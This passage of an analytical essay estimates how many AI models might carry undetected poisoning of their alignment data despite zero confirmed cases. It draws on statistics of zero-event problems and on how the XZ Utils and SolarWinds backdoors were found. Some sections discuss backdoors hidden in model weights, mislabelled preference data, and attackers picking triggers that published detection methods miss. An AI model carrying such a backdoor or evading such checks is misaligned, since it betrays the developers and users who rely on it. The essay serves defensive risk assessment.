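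These bounds give the most models that attackers could plausibly have poisoned, which may be far more than they have poisoned. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain the difference with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known rate for the old one.

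Winkler and colleagues then assumed, as a doctor might, that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one and very unlikely to be five times worse. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk was 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%. They also tried several standard ways of representing no prior knowledge, which gave upper bounds from close to zero to 1.8%. When there are no events to count, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

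Doctors assessing a new agent could start from the old agent's record. The closest comparisons for alignment data are spam filters and other systems that learn from feedback, but attackers reach those systems by quite different routes. Two careful people could therefore start with very different beliefs about how likely poisoning is, and still disagree after learning that there are no confirmed cases.

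Using pessimistic estimates at every step isn't a safe way around this, because it can make a real problem seem less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who had a disorder and was the first to test positive for it in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false alarm rate put the chance that she had the disorder below 2%, while their best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%.

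The same mistake is possible with c. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. Someone who picks deliberately low values for detection, attribution and disclosure will get a c far below what they believe, and will conclude that the empty record is worthless.

### How two hidden compromises came to light

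Investigators have confirmed several cases of attackers hiding a backdoor in ordinary software that people trusted. These cases give some idea of what the three steps look like in practice.

One of them is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux systems. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), two releases contained the malicious code, one from late February 2024 and one from 9 March. The code could compromise SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Most of it was in the project's public files, disguised as test data, but the part that activated it was only in the packaged releases, so someone reading the public source code would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

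Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to a security mailing list on 29 March, described how he found the backdoor and wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher". Logins on his test systems had begun to use a lot of processing power, and a tool that checks for memory errors was producing odd results. He timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the tainted version and 0.3 seconds without it.

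The attacker had tried to prevent this kind of discovery. The backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and the slowdown disappeared when Freund first started the SSH server by hand. The second release also included changes meant to stop the memory errors. If the backdoor had run faster, Freund might never have looked for it, and the tainted releases, which had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux, could have spread to a great many servers.

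Once Freund looked, confirming and disclosing the backdoor was easy. Scrambled commands inside fake test files are almost impossible to explain as an accident, and he had no product to protect. He told Linux distributors first, then the public. A flipped label in a private preference dataset can be explained as an accident, and the people in a position to find it do have a product to protect. A backdoor in a model's weights also wouldn't slow the model noticeably, because producing a token usually takes about the same amount of calculation whatever the weights are.

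The SolarWinds attack took much longer to discover. In 2020, attackers put a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. WIRED reported that the updates infected at least nine US federal agencies, and that the attackers had been inside victims' networks for four to nine months before the campaign became public.

Others had seen signs of the SolarWinds compromise earlier. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) quotes WIRED's finding that in late May 2020 the US Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion, but didn't realise what it had found. The security firm Volexity, while investigating a break-in at a think tank, concluded that the SolarWinds server was the likely source. But Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access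 Emails* (2020) reports that Volexity didn't fully understand how the breach had happened and so felt unable to report the circumstances to SolarWinds.

Another security firm, FireEye, finally exposed the campaign because the intruders had broken into its own systems. In his congressional testimony, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, traced the discovery to an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, 2021). People often register new phones when a popular model comes out, and Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him as calling it a "severity-zero alert". FireEye asked the employee anyway, and he hadn't registered a new phone.

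More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. After exhausting almost every other lead, they took apart the Orion software. An executive quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) said they went through 50,000 lines of code to establish that it contained a backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). According to The Record, Senator Mark Warner believed the intrusion would still be undetected if FireEye hadn't revealed it.

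The Justice Department had detected something without recognising the attack, and Volexity had a suspect but couldn't explain the breach. A developer with a puzzling model and incomplete data records could easily get stuck at either point. Mandia said that his staff at FireEye recognised signs of a foreign intelligence service by comparing the intrusion with their records of thousands of earlier investigations. Nobody has comparable records of poisoned alignment data, because no case has been confirmed.

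Mandia told Congress that organisations are reluctant to share information about breaches quickly because they fear lawsuits, lost shareholder value and bad publicity. He was asking for legal protection for companies that do share it, so he had reason to emphasise the problem, but his own company disclosed promptly without relying on such protection.

### Why the known cases mislead

We can't compare XZ Utils and SolarWinds with any compromises that are still hidden, so concluding from these two cases that hidden compromises are eventually discovered would be the survivorship bias that Banerjee warned about.

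For example, suppose attackers carry out 100 hidden compromises. Half are clumsy, with a c of 0.5, and half are careful, with a c of 0.02. On average, 25 of the clumsy ones and one of the careful ones become public. A researcher who studied those 26 cases would conclude that hidden compromises typically have about a 50% chance of exposure. The true average is 26%, and the careful ones have only a 2% chance.

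Both discoveries involved luck. A half-second delay exposed one backdoor and a second phone exposed the other, so attackers who avoided those mistakes might well have succeeded, though there is no way to tell how many have.

Even so, we can infer something from the absence of confirmed poisonings by comparing it with the software cases. Attackers have hidden backdoors in software, and investigators have found them, often enough for several cases to become public. If alignment-data poisoning were as common and as easy to confirm, we would expect to know of a case by now. It is probably rarer, harder to confirm, or both, but we can't tell which from the number of confirmed cases alone.

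### Shared blind spots

The formula (1 − c)^N is valid only if each poisoning has an independent chance of being exposed. Those chances are not fully independent, because AI developers can buy data from the same suppliers and use similar filters, and they learn about detection from the same published research. A backdoor that one company's tests miss may also get past the other companies' tests.

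Suppose there is a 50% chance that every developer has the same blind spot, so that c, the chance that a poisoning is confirmed, is zero for all of them, and a 50% chance that c is 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the chance that ten poisonings leave no confirmed case rises from 35% to 55%. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that ten poisonings had occurred would then lower that estimate to 12% instead of 8%.

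The difference grows with the number of poisonings. If each independently had a 10% chance of confirmation, the chance that a hundred of them would leave no confirmed case would be about 1 in 38,000. With the possible shared blind spot, it would be about one in two. The rule of three then sets no limit on the number of poisonings, because the chance of no confirmed case never drops to 5%, however many there are.

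In the SolarWinds attack, the victims' silences were not independent evidence that Orion was safe. Mandia said that the implant led to breaches at dozens of organisations and made thousands more vulnerable, and that the victims had no idea until the authorities or a business partner told them. Someone who had counted each organisation's silence as separate evidence in the autumn of 2020 would have become extremely confident that Orion was safe. Once FireEye published ways to detect the backdoor, other organisations could search for it. A first confirmed poisoning might similarly help other AI developers search for the same attack, particularly if it involved a supplier that several of them used.

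The number of models in the calculation may also be misleading. Many production models are updates or fine-tuned versions of others, so 200 names can represent far fewer separate training efforts. The bound also depends on how many of the models anyone has examined with methods that could find a backdoor. If only 20 have been examined this way, and problems in the other 180 would have gone unnoticed, the upper bound for the 20 is about 15%, even if any poisoning in them was certain to be confirmed. That bound would apply to the other 180 only if the 20 were a fair sample, and they may not be, because outside researchers mostly examine open models.

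### Crude attacks, careful attacks and new ones

A single value of c also obscures how much c can vary between kinds of attack. If there had been five crude poisonings, each with a c of 0.5, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be only 3%. Someone who had put the probability of those five poisonings at 20% should therefore lower it to below 1%. If the five were careful poisonings with a c of 0.01, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be 95%, and the same 20% should fall only to 19%.

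An attacker can often choose how easy an attack is to detect. Gmail's spammers could hardly avoid being conspicuous, but someone who wants a backdoor for one target can study the published detection methods and pick a trigger those methods are likely to miss.

Finally, the rule of three applies to a constant rate, and the rate of poisoning may change over time. If 150 of the 200 models came out before agents gave attackers much reason to act, only the other 50 are evidence about the current rate. The upper bound for those 50 is 6% with perfect confirmation and 60% if c is 0.1. Newer models have also had less time for anyone to find a problem. Freund found the xz backdoor about a month after the first tainted release, and the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for up to nine months, so the lack of confirmed cases among models released this summer is little evidence yet that they are clean.
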